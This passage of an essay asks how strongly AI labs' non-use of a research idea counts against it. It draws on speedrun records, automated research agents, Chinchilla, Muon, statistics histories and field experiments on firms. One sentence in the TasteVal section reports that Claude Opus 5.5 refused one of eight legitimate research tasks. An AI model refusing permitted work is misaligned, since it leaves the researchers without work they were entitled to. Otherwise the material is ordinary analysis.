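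If the gains from the most important ideas grow with scale, outsiders often can't test those ideas. Someone with one chip could have fairly compared an LSTM with a transformer and seen a useful gain, but little sign of how large it would become. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse and large ones better. An outsider testing such a method on a small model would discard it after the first experiment.

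A success in a small model is also weak evidence that an idea would help a lab. The gain may come from a poorly tuned baseline, it may overlap with something the lab already does, or it may shrink as models get larger, as Muon's did between 130 million and 1.2 billion parameters. A reader who knows only that a method sped up a small model by 30 per cent should expect a smaller gain in a large one, and quite possibly none.

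But labs start with small experiments too, so they may drop a method that helps only at scale. In that case, its absence from their models is poor evidence against it. Tests on small models could miss the mistake in the 2020 rule for dividing the budget, for example, because the rule agrees with the corrected version in the range that the OpenAI team tested and goes wrong only beyond it. Gundlach and colleagues caution that it is often unclear which rule a given developer followed.

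### What people still find in well-tuned code

A system that many people have already tried hard to improve is useful for testing whether experts miss easy gains. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model starts from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Contestants must reach a fixed prediction error on a standard collection of web text, using eight H100 graphics processors, and they publish the code for every record.

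METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the competition's history. The first run, in May 2024, took 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and reduced the time to about 86 seconds. In June the company Recursive reported in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* that its automated research system had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. That time is about 35 times as fast as the first run.

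Most of that improvement is weak evidence about neglected ideas, because the starting code was far behind published research. METR sorted the records up to March by the source of their main idea. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, and ideas adapted from existing work contributed another factor of 3.0. Ideas that originated in the speedrun contributed a factor of 1.6. This last factor is the relevant one for untried ideas, and it is still large, because it reduces training time by more than a third.

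The record stalled near three minutes until July 2025, by which time the contestants had used the obvious published tricks. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes how the time then fell by a fifth, often through ideas that nobody had published elsewhere. Someone applying Li's rule in July could reasonably have concluded that little was left to find. The sixteen changes it lists include starting each training sequence at the beginning of a document, which saved about three seconds, and deleting part of the network's first layer, which saved one and a half. None saved more than about four seconds.

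Plain mistakes also survived. In early 2026 an AI system called Station found that the compiled program had been silently ignoring one of the settings in the code. The program was short and public, yet people had missed the mistake for months while competing to speed it up.

In July METR (2026) estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. One per cent of DeepSeek-V3's training run is nearly 28,000 chip-hours, which would cost many times $2,500 to rent. A lab would buy improvements at this price if they carried over to its own models.

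### Automated search after expert tuning

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, tested whether an AI agent could improve nanochat, his program for training a small language model, which he had already tuned. The agent edited the training code, ran short experiments, and kept whatever helped. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy applied all of them to a larger model, and they reduced the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to Schmid in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*. Among other things, Karpathy had overlooked a missing multiplier in a normalization step.

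Some critics replied that Google, Microsoft and others had used automated searches of this kind for years. Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker because they could not read papers, write arbitrary code or learn from earlier experiments in the same way. Calling both "automated search" hid this difference, so an outsider who hears that a lab has "already tried" an idea should ask how closely the lab's version resembled it.

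More improvements followed Karpathy's 20. By June, Recursive's system had beaten the best previous result on a related nanochat task, reaching the same error 1.3 times as fast. In October, Zhang and Yu reported that their new version of Muon clearly outperformed NorMuon, a demanding baseline because it was the version used in the best results on both nanochat and the speedrun. Du and Su (2026), in *The Newton-Muon Optimizer*, made an easier comparison with the speedrun's fourth record. Their method needed 6 per cent fewer steps and about 4 per cent less time, but dozens of records have followed that one, so the result doesn't establish that their method would improve the current code.

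A second speedrun track counts training steps instead of time and allows changes mainly to the optimizer and its settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which AI agents made about 10,000 training runs on it. The best agent reached 2,930 steps, 2 per cent below the human record of 2,990. By August, people had submitted a new entry with a claimed 2,600 steps, which suggests that the agents had left considerable room for improvement.

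That month the company ran a stricter test, described in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. It gave 18 models the tuned starting code, which needed 3,290 steps, and cut off their internet access. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reduced this to 2,726 steps, closing 82 per cent of the gap to the human record. None of the models found a fundamentally new method. They mostly had the same ideas, all similar to published ones, and differed in how well they tested them.

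The weaker models often rejected good ideas. They gave up on whole families of methods after a single noisy run, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the method was bad. Grok 4.5 twice discarded row normalization because of its own programming errors. The stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retested failed ideas whenever the rest of the recipe changed. Claude Opus 5 set a new record by returning to a setting it had already tuned. Human researchers face the same problem. A lab that tried an idea two years ago and dropped it has learned only how one implementation worked with the recipe of that time.

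All of this evidence comes from public code, and nobody outside the labs knows how many of these improvements the labs found years ago. A lab has more people and far more computation than the speedrun's contestants, but its codebase is also much larger than the 630-line program Karpathy's agent edited, and mistakes are harder to find in a larger codebase. The speedrun and nanochat results therefore make it plausible that labs overlook similar things, but they don't show how often.

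Size is another obstacle, because leading models can have 100 billion parameters or more, hundreds of times as many as the speedrun's model. Some tricks that save seconds in the speedrun would do nothing for models that large. Prime Intellect itself isn't strongly convinced that methods from the speedrun would be useful in real model training. Muon, the best-known exception, became popular through an early record and then spread to much larger models. Public records also leave out failed attempts, so they can't show what share of untried ideas would work.

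### How efficiently experts search

An expert can fail to find an improvement because there is none, or because the expert chose the wrong experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how much the choice of experiments matters in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight new research tasks on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. They then recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The experts first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field, and at least two then attempted each task.

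The experts and the AI models designed experiments and interpreted the results. The same coding agent ran all the experiments so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 GPU. The experts could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computation as the best expert attempt on each task. At that rate, the model could reach in about 17 hours a score that took the expert all 40. The size of the advantage is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task barely changed the result. An average attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert.

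These experts knew their fields and had a fair chance to prepare, yet they could have reached the same results with less than half the computation by choosing better experiments. So capable people may leave good options untested even on problems they have worked on. But these experts worked alone for a limited time, whereas a lab can put a whole team on a question for months.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas. None contained a major component missing from the existing literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. The better results mostly came from combining published parts in ways nobody had published. If this is typical, labs are more likely to have missed a useful combination of known methods than a single famous method, and they may not have tried the combination even if they have read all the relevant papers.

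Labs can now use the same models to search more widely, which should make the non-use argument stronger for ideas that are easy to test and score. Wider search should help much less with ideas whose benefits are hard to measure. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation scores, so models had to build their own measures of progress. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts had been able to see their scores. Many safety ideas are as hard to score as these four tasks were for the models.

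## Histories of methods that were neglected and later adopted

Controlled tests can show whether an idea works, but not how long labs take to adopt a good one. The adoption lag is the time between an idea's first workable statement and its routine use. During that time, the non-use argument would have counted against a method that later proved good. The histories below give some of these lags, and most of them show which of the five links between a good idea and visible use failed.

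### Betting on larger language models

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as the largest GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text from the internet, but it could translate, do arithmetic and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples.

Little about GPT-3's design was new. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, and a team at Baidu published early measurements of how models improve as they and their training data grow. Together these amounted to a rough plan for GPT-3, so 2017 is a reasonable date for the first workable statement of the idea.

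Google Brain, DeepMind, Facebook and Microsoft could all have scaled up language models as OpenAI did with GPT-3. Gwern Branwen (2020) argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that OpenAI's richest rivals had the people, chips and budgets, and lacked only the conviction that it would work. GPT-3 cost roughly $5 million to train and took only about twice as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Yet as of 26 October 2020, nearly five months after the GPT-3 paper appeared, no other lab had announced a comparable model with more than 17 billion parameters, the size of Microsoft's earlier Turing-NLG.

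Gwern explains each lab's approach to scaling differently. Google Brain preferred work that might soon end up in a product such as Google Translate. DeepMind expected to build intelligence by finding the right algorithm for each ability before scaling it up. OpenAI had less money and fewer people than DeepMind and could not have won with that approach, so it had little to lose by betting on scale.

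This is an outsider's account of what other people believed, and the rivals had better reasons for caution than it suggests. Several had already trained models larger than GPT-2. Gwern admits having taken the results as a sign that the gains were tailing off, and having expected that going much beyond 100 billion parameters would be hard to justify. Gwern also knew of nobody who had made numerical predictions of what GPT-3 would be able to do. A research director at Google looking at the same results could sensibly have spent the money on something else.

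In an online discussion of GPT-3, one reader suggested that a bigger model might not repay its cost. Another participant put the chance of that at 30 per cent or more, but thought a company would be mad not to spend a billion dollars on the remaining chance that it would. On this view, OpenAI's rivals should have tested the idea even if they were right to doubt it. They had all heard of larger models, but only OpenAI had tested the idea at a size where the result would be obvious.

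By May 2022, according to Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, several organizations had built their own versions of GPT-3, Facebook was releasing one to the public, and DeepMind and Google Brain were both giving priority to larger models. Gwern had wrongly expected OpenAI's rivals to be too set in their ways to change course until it was too late. OpenAI took about three years to act on the published ideas, and its rivals took another two to follow. Someone who dismissed the idea in 2019 because Google wasn't using it would have been badly misled, but the same argument would have been much more reliable against an idea that a competitor had demonstrated two years earlier.

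John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, later suggested that the delay was even longer. In an interview that TeamDay's *John Schulman* summarizes, he says that with full hindsight, a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, in 2018 or 2019. His example is nanoGPT, a training program written by one person that runs on a single machine.

That remark depends heavily on full hindsight. The few people would have needed to know which text to collect, how much of it to use, and how to turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant, and the field took years to learn this. People also mostly use nanoGPT to train models far smaller than GPT-3, so a small team might still have needed a large budget. The remark is decent evidence that no great invention was missing in 2018, but much weaker evidence that anyone at the time should have known what to do.

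Schulman also describes OpenAI's Universe project, which set out to collect many video games and web tasks for training AI agents. The project failed, but Schulman now thinks the idea was deeply correct and about a decade ahead of its time. For some years afterwards, anyone who inferred from the lack of such training that it didn't work would have been right. That changed as models improved, so a lab's old negative result is weaker evidence about an idea each year.

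### How much text a model needs

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (January 2020), mistakenly recommended using most of any extra computation to add parameters rather than training text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (March 2022), found that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion. People usually call this the Chinchilla result, after the model DeepMind trained to test it.

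GPT-3 shows how large the error was. OpenAI trained its 175 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens, which is fewer than two tokens per parameter. Under the corrected rule, it should have used about 20. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the same amount of computation could have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on about one trillion tokens. If the corrected rule is right, that model would have predicted text better than GPT-3. It would also have cost less than a third as much to run.

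DeepMind made a similar comparison with real models. It trained Chinchilla with about the same amount of computation as its earlier model Gopher, but gave it a quarter as many parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests.

Kaplan's team had run the right kind of experiment but misread the results, so it didn't recognise the gain. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute this partly to the learning rate, which falls towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team used the same long schedule for all its models and judged how a model would do with less text by its error partway through, before the learning rate had come down. This distorted the comparison.

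On the public record, the most capable AI companies spent 26 months following a rule that wasted much of their computation. Any of them could have checked the rule and profited from correcting it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction was worth a factor of about 3.7 by 2023. This looks like a very strong counterexample to the argument that labs would already use a good idea, because the better method was simple to state and made models better and cheaper.

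But according to Buck Shlegeris and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla result before DeepMind published it. If so, at least three labs had found the mistake, and the last link in the argument failed for part of those 26 months, because some insiders knew what to do and outsiders couldn't see it.

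If an outsider had proposed in 2021 that labs train smaller models on far more text, a critic could have pointed to GPT-3 and replied that OpenAI would already be doing this if it worked. The critic would have been wrong to dismiss the idea, which was good, but could have correctly predicted that the labs would work it out without help.

It would also have been a mistake to publish the idea on the assumption that every lab already knew it. Google Brain had the same parent company as DeepMind, but it had evidently not learned of the result in time to use it. In April 2022 it announced PaLM, a very large model that *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* describes as undertrained by the new rule.

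How much this changes the lesson depends on when the insiders found out, which Buck and Anders don't say. If Anthropic and OpenAI were only a few weeks ahead of DeepMind's paper, the labs did overlook a large gain for about two years. If they were a year ahead, they corrected the error fairly quickly, and the delay in the published history mostly reflects their secrecy. It is also unclear how many people knew, or whether either lab had already trained a large model the new way.

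Labs adopted the result quickly once it was public. In February 2023, eleven months after the paper, Meta released the LLaMA models, all trained on more than 20 tokens of text per parameter.

### Muon, from a competition to production

At each training step, an optimizer computes a matrix of proposed changes for each matrix of parameters, and a few directions usually dominate these changes. Muon rescales the changes so that they are about the same size in every direction, then applies them.

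Keller Jordan described Muon in a blog post in 2024, after it helped set a record in the NanoGPT speedrun. In February 2025 a team at Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, reported using it to train a model with 16 billion parameters on 5.7 trillion tokens of text. *MONA* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the team found it crucial at that size to add weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, and a correction for the shape of each matrix. A lab that had tried Muon on a large model without these additions might well have rejected it.

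Developers of large production models soon adopted Muon. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites the technical reports of Kimi K2 from 2025 and of GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.8-Flash from 2026. Li and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan add Kimi K3, and put it and DeepSeek-V4 at a trillion parameters each. Adam and its variant AdamW had been the standard optimizers for over a decade, and Muon, which came from a hobbyists' competition, displaced them at several companies within about two years.

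These companies adopted Muon without waiting for an explanation of why it works. Shen and colleagues write that researchers still don't know under what conditions it beats AdamW. In their small experiments, Muon made fast progress early in training but slowed down near the end, and switching to AdamW for the last stretch looked promising. Muon was also only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as AdamW in tests by Wen and colleagues. But it was public, easy to try and easy to score, and labs wanted what it offered. Based on the non-use argument, one would expect a lag of about a year for an idea like that.

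The lag before Kimi K2 becomes seven years if one counts from Shampoo, a related optimizer from 2018. Mehta, Dandekar and colleagues (2025), in *Muon*, point out that without momentum (a running average of recent steps), Muon makes exactly the same changes as Shampoo. Shampoo computes these changes through heavy matrix calculations, while Muon approximates them with a few matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do very fast. On this count, the step that failed was adoption, because Shampoo took too much computation to run.

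Someone who dismissed Shampoo in 2022 because labs didn't use it may have been right about that method, but would have been wrong to dismiss the principle behind it. People who argue from non-use rarely say whether they are rejecting a method or its underlying principle. The difference matters because a researcher with an unused idea might do better to look for a version that needs less compute instead of giving up.

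The companies on this list are all Chinese, and all publish fairly detailed technical reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely describe their optimizers, so outsiders can't tell whether they adopted Muon early, adopted it late, or had something better all along.

### Decades of delay in statistics and engineering

Much longer delays before adoption are easy to find outside AI companies. Radford Neal, the statistician who objected to Bai Li's rule for research ideas, had three examples in mind.

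The first example is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which approximates a calculation central to Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian describes uncertainty about unknown quantities with a probability distribution and then has to average over it, which is usually impossible to do exactly when there are many unknowns. Markov chain Monte Carlo takes a random walk through the possible values, following rules that ensure it visits each region in proportion to its probability. A simple average over the values visited therefore comes close to the right answer.

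Physicists invented Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method for sampling from probability distributions, in the early 1950s. *Biometrika*, a leading statistics journal, published a more general version in 1970, and some engineers and computer scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, began using the method in the early 1980s. Bayesian statisticians started using it only around 1990, about 40 years after the physicists' work and 20 years after the *Biometrika* paper.

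Li wondered whether the method had combined ideas that nobody expected to work. Neal thought instead that nobody had considered the method and rejected it, because nobody who knew what the physicists could do also knew what Bayesians were stuck on. Statisticians could have read the 1970 paper without noticing that it solved their problem, so in the sense that matters here, they had not heard of the idea. Scarce computing time in the 1950s may excuse some of the delay, but Neal says the methods of that decade would have worked directly on many Bayesian problems.

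The slow adoption of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is hard to explain by ignorance alone. The method gives a random-walk sampler something like momentum, so that it travels a long way in one direction instead of jittering near its starting point. Physicists published it in 1987. Neal began using it for Bayesian neural networks in 1992 and showed that it was often hundreds or thousands of times faster than simpler methods. He gave conference talks about it and made it a major theme of a thesis and then a book. Other statisticians mostly carried on without it until he wrote a review in 2010, which caught on for reasons that are unclear. Standard software such as Stan now relies on it.

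The lag was at least 23 years, even though the speedup was far larger than anything claimed for Muon. Neal blames the incentives of academic research. He argues that learning an unfamiliar tool takes a lot of effort, and that researchers help their careers more by developing their own ideas than by extending someone else's, even when their own are worse.

Neal's last example concerns error-correcting codes, which add extra bits to a message so that the receiver can repair errors introduced in transmission. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 how much information a noisy channel can carry almost without error, but his proof didn't provide a practical code that came close to that limit. In 1963 Robert Gallager invented low-density parity-check codes, in which each check covers only a few of the bits. For many years afterwards, standard textbooks said that practical codes were unlikely ever to get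 near Shannon's limit. In 1996 Neal and David MacKay showed that a slight variation on Gallager's codes came very close to it. Turbo codes, a different invention, had done about as well a few years earlier.

Gallager's codes had been in print for 33 years. Decoding them would have been difficult for a computer of the 1960s, but surely not for one of the 1980s. Neal thinks there was no good reason not to investigate them, and compares the neglect to nobody pointing a telescope at Saturn because Venus had turned out to be rather featureless. Engineers didn't test Gallager's codes because they believed the codes they were already studying were about as good as codes could get.

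Neal took part in two of these histories, so he may not be impartial about how obvious the methods were. Still, the dates show that a field full of clever people does not always notice a published method that is a hundred times better than its own.

These histories apply less well to AI labs, because labs compete for customers. A statistician who used a slow method in 1995 lost some time but did not risk losing customers to a rival. A lab that ignored a hundredfold speedup for 23 years would have gone out of business long before the 23 years were up.

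### Drug companies and the shapes of proteins

Drug companies are a closer match to AI labs, because they are rich, employ many scientists and compete for profit. A protein is a long chain that folds into a particular shape, and the shape helps determine which drugs will bind to it. In 2018 DeepMind entered CASP13, a contest held every two years to predict protein structures. Its program AlphaFold came first by a comfortable margin in the category for new kinds of fold, as Mohammed AlQuraishi, who also competed, recounts in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*.

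AlQuraishi was more surprised that DeepMind beat the drug industry than that it beat the universities. In a passage quoted by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, AlQuraishi asks how Novartis, Pfizer and other drug companies, with hundreds of thousands of employees, let a complete newcomer win on a problem that matters far more to them than to DeepMind's parent company. AlQuraishi thinks the reverse, a drug company suddenly beating every technology company at image recognition, would be absurd, and blames drug companies for cutting back basic research while they built up their sales forces.

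A drug company could reply that predicted structures weren't worth much to it. The pharmacologist Bryan Roth later compared predictions from AlphaFold and a similar program with 20 experimental structures known to Roth's laboratory, from an important family of drug targets. About half the predictions were pretty good and about half weren't particularly useful, and AlphaFold's confidence score didn't distinguish the two groups. Roth continued to determine structures by experiment.

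AlQuraishi has a good answer to this, which is that certain drug companies hold private collections of structures that, for some families of proteins, rival or exceed the public database. These companies evidently thought structures were worth paying for, so a cheaper way to get them should have interested them too. Roth's test also used later programs than the one that won in 2018, and a tool that works half the time can still be worth having. The companies probably did neglect something valuable, but how much they lost by doing so is unclear.

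This case has no adoption lag to measure, because AlphaFold still had to be invented and no published method was going unused. The companies left the problem to others, so testing is again the closest of the five links.

### A theorem that nobody was looking for

3-SAT is a basic logic problem in which one must assign "true" or "false" to each of many variables to satisfy a long list of short conditions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the assumption that any method for solving it must take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Theorists had worked with this assumption for about 25 years, and many of their results on the difficulty of other problems depended on it.

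OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis in work the company released on 26 October 2026, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The refutation came with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) and says its model discovered the core algorithm on 16 October.

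The simpler proofs make this case relevant to neglected ideas because they suggest that the answer was not far beyond what human experts could understand, or even write down, yet a large and very able community had missed it. Anyone who argued in 2020 that somebody would already have found a faster algorithm if one existed was wrong.

The experts were simplifying a proof they had already seen, so their work doesn't show that they could have found it in days by themselves. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's observation that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to it. Before October, anyone trying to refute the hypothesis risked spending years on work that led nowhere.

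Two labs also reached the result at about the same time. This fits fairly well with Bai Li's rule that new tools open gaps, which people then close quickly. Nobody had stated the algorithm before, so there was no delay in adopting it. It was wrong to argue that experts using the old tools would already have found it, but a prediction that several labs would soon find it with the new tools would have been correct.

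### How often neglect happens

The table puts the dates side by side.

| Method | First workable statement | Who could have used it | Adopted | Adoption lag | Link that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much larger language models | 2017 | Google Brain, DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft | OpenAI in 2020, others by 2022 | 3 to 5 years | Testing |
| More text per parameter | March 2022 in public, earlier in private | Every lab with a large model | By early 2023 | Under a year from publication | Recognition, then visibility |
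| Muon | 2024, or 2018 as Shampoo | Every lab | 2025 and 2026 | About 1 year, or 7 | Adoption, for Shampoo |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Early 1950s | Bayesian statisticians | About 1990 | About 40 years | Hearing |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 1987 | Bayesian statisticians | After 2010 | At least 23 years | Adoption |
| Low-density parity-check codes | 1963 | Communications engineers | After 1996 | At least 33 years | Testing |
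| Protein structure prediction with AlphaFold | 2018 | Drug companies could have worked on the problem | Unclear | Not measurable | Testing |
| Faster algorithm for 3-SAT | October 2026 | Complexity theorists | Simplified within days | None | None, since nobody had stated it |

This table can't be used to estimate a typical adoption lag, because every method in it was chosen for having worked and for making a good story. This applies both to the lag of perhaps a year or so for a company that has seen a clear demonstration and to the lag of decades for a university department.

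Histories of this kind leave out good ideas that people adopted at once, such as the straightforward uses of BERT, so neglect looks more common than it is. They also leave out good ideas that are still unused, which makes neglect look rarer and shorter than it is. We can't tell from the histories alone which error is larger.

A list of good methods that labs neglected for years doesn't show how strongly non-use counts against an idea, because that also depends on how many good methods the labs adopted promptly. Suppose a historian finds ten neglected methods. If the labs promptly adopted 990 other good methods, they missed 1 per cent of the good ones. Assuming, as before, a 2 per cent chance of seeing a bad idea in use, non-use then has a Bayes factor of 98 against an idea, which is close to a refutation. If the labs promptly adopted only ten others, they missed half, and the factor is about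 2.

Kokotajlo asked for examples of whole industries failing to invest in an important technology, to test the argument that human-level AI must be far away because big corporations would otherwise be spending half their research budgets on it. Kokotajlo reasoned that the argument would be stronger if nobody could find an example. That is fair, but AlphaFold and other examples, however many, would only show that such failures happen. Estimating how often they happen would also require looking at industries that invested in time and those that rightly ignored a technology that came to nothing.

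Predictions written down in advance are less prone to this problem. Gwern's list in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, from May 2022, is useful because Gwern had been right about the most famous neglected idea in the field and later recorded how some of the predictions turned out. Several of the others did worse. Gwern thought that much simpler networks might replace the transformer's attention mechanism, but later noted that they had remained inferior and nobody used them in practice. Gwern also expected the largest vision models to become robust to images designed to fool them. By 2025 nobody had shown this, and researchers had abandoned the line of work.

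Gwern was also sceptical of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 are both mixture-of-experts models, although Gwern maintains that the 2025 designs had little in common with those of 2021. A history that included only the bet on scaling would make Gwern's judgement of neglected ideas look far more reliable than it was.

A fair sample would have to start from a list of methods compiled without knowing which ones succeeded. Researchers could list every new training method published at the main machine-learning conferences in 2018, including the hundreds now forgotten, and pick some at random. They would then retest each one as Wen and colleagues retested optimizers, with equal tuning and at several sizes. They would need to decide beforehand what counts as the same idea, because otherwise Shampoo and Muon could be counted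 as either a quick success or a seven-year failure. A good method that was still unused at the end would be counted with a lag of "more than eight years" rather than left out.

The hardest part would be finding out what labs had done with each method. Only internal records could settle whether a lab had missed it, tested it and misread the result, or used it quietly for years, as some insiders may have done with the Chinchilla result. Even without those records, a sample with thirty good methods would be enough to tell whether labs visibly miss 1 per cent of good ideas or half of them.

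## Experiments and data on firms that leave gains unused

A few economists have measured firms' neglect of profitable methods more directly than is possible from histories of successful methods. They chose a set of firms, gave them a method that should raise profits, and observed whether they used it. None of these firms trains AI models, but the non-use argument relies on a general belief that competition makes firms adopt whatever would profit them, and researchers can test that belief on any firm that has rivals.

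### Free advice for Indian textile mills

In *Does Management Matter?* (2011), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues offered free management consulting to cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai. The firms were large, with about 270 employees each, and had typically been running for 20 years. Of the 66 firms the consultants telephoned, 17 agreed to take part. Most of the others said they didn't need help with management or that it would take too much of their directors' time.

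The researchers randomly chose 14 plants for the full treatment and 6 for comparison. Consultants spent a month at every plant diagnosing its problems, then another four months at the 14 treated plants helping managers fix them. The consultants focused on 38 practices common in American, European and Japanese factories, such as servicing looms before they break, reviewing defects every day, and labelling yarn so that people can find it. The share of these practices in use rose from about 26 per cent to 63 per cent at the treated plants, and by about 12 percentage points at the comparison plants.

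Defects in the treated plants fell by about a third relative to the others, and yarn stocks fell by 16 per cent. Output rose by about 5 per cent, though that result is less certain. The owners would not show their accounts, so Bloom and colleagues had to calculate productivity and profit from these results. They first estimated that productivity rose by 11 per cent, then raised the estimate to 17 per cent in the version they published in 2013. They put the extra profit at roughly $230,000 a year, from changes that cost less than $3,000 per firm before consultants' fees. The owners also copied the practices to their other plants, so they evidently thought the changes had worked.

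Every two months, the consultants recorded why each plant still lacked each practice. At the start, owners had never heard of about 15 per cent of the practices. Roughly three times as many were missing because owners knew of them but wrongly thought they wouldn't be profitable. Many preferred to run a loom until it broke. Others saw no need to record defects because their cloth was as good as their neighbours', which was also poor. Half the firms had invested $140,000 or more over the two years of the study, so money wasn't the obstacle. But owners were short of time. They already worked 68 hours a week and often took months to act on a practice even after accepting that it was a good idea.

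The most common failure was that owners had never tested their opinion about preventive maintenance. The consultants usually changed the owners' minds by servicing a few looms as a trial and showing them the result.

### A better way to cut pentagons

Firms in Sialkot, Pakistan, make about 30 million footballs a year, including balls for the largest global brands. A standard ball has 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons, which workers called cutters stamp out of sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. Hexagons fit together with little waste, but pentagons leave gaps, and with the usual die even experienced cutters wasted 20 to 24 per cent of each sheet.

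*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) describes a nearly free improvement that appears to have gone largely unused among the 135 competing soccer-ball makers of Sialkot, Pakistan. The researchers paid a consultant $4,125 to find an improvement for the industry, but he couldn't. Then one of them happened to watch a YouTube video of a Chinese factory that laid out its pentagons differently. The researchers designed a die for that layout, which got about 272 pentagons from a sheet instead of 250. They learned only afterwards that mathematicians had published the pattern in 1990 and that it was in Wikipedia's entry on the pentagon. Two of the city's largest firms may have known of it, but no other firm the researchers visited was using it.

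The die cut total costs by about 1 per cent, which is worth having when profit margins are around 8 per cent. A typical firm could recover the cost of switching in 43 days, or 22 if it got the die for free. In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms and showed their cutters how to use it. Fifteen months later, only five of those firms had made more than 1,000 balls with it.

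More than 90 per cent of firms in Sialkot paid their cutters purely by the piece. Suppose a cutter earns 1.5 rupees per ball, a typical rate, and spends a third of the time on pentagons. If the unfamiliar die doubles the time the pentagons take and the piece rate stays the same, each ball takes a third longer and the cutter's hourly earnings fall by a quarter. The owner saves about 2 rupees of material on a ball that costs 211 rupees to make. Raising the piece rate to 2 rupees would fully compensate the cutter and still leave the owner about 1.5 rupees per ball better off.

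The doubling is a deliberately pessimistic assumption. When the researchers later timed cutters with the new die, a sheet took only about 27 per cent longer than usual. But the cutters couldn't have known that in advance, and they were the people the owners asked. One cutter, Mohammed Iqlal Urfnana, told Marketplace in *We don't hate change, sometimes change hates us* (2014) that he had warned the owner the die wouldn't work and that it meant lower daily wages for cutters. At another firm, a cutter privately told the researchers that he got 10 to 12 extra pieces from a sheet. When the owner walked in and asked, he said two to four. The owner then had him cut a sheet on the spot, saw him produce 275 pentagons in under two and a half minutes, and later adopted the die.

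Atkin and colleagues show with a simple model that it can be sensible for owners to take advice from people with a reason to mislead them. A new tool might be slower and save no material, slower but save material, or faster. Owner and cutter agree about the first and the last, so an owner who follows the cutter's advice goes wrong only with a tool that saves material but takes more time. The previous new die in Sialkot, from 1994, cut two pentagons at once and was faster. All 14 owners who remembered its arrival said they had adopted it within six months, and 23 of 24 recalled no resistance from cutters.

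The Bayes factor differs greatly between the two dies. Five of 35 firms visibly used the new die, which puts the chance of visible use at 14 per cent. If a bad die has a 2 per cent chance of being in use, finding that a firm with the new die doesn't use it gives a factor of only 1.14 against the die. For the faster die, the chance of use was perhaps 95 per cent, even allowing for overly favourable memories, so non-use would give a factor of nearly 20. The same firms made both decisions, and the main difference was whether the people who had to use the tool gained from it.

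To test this explanation, the researchers returned in September 2013 and offered some firms bonuses for one cutter ($150) and one printer ($120), about a month's earnings each, if the workers showed the owner that they could use the new die well. Of the 13 firms in this group that hadn't yet adopted the die, five did so within six months. None of the 13 non-adopters in the comparison group did, although one adopted it later. The numbers are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

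The bonuses probably didn't work just by making the switch cheaper, since the typical firm stood to save about $413 a month, more than the researchers paid out in total. Even if the bonuses were a necessary cost of switching, waiting would have made sense for nine in ten of the firms that hadn't adopted only if they faced interest rates of roughly 14 per cent a month or more. Owners reported paying 9 to 25 per cent a year.

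Owners could have offered such a bonus themselves. When asked why they hadn't, some said workers would expect more bonuses in future, and others said they hadn't thought of it. One of the city's largest firms, which paid a monthly salary with a performance bonus, bought 40 of the dies without having received a free one.

### Kicking on fourth down

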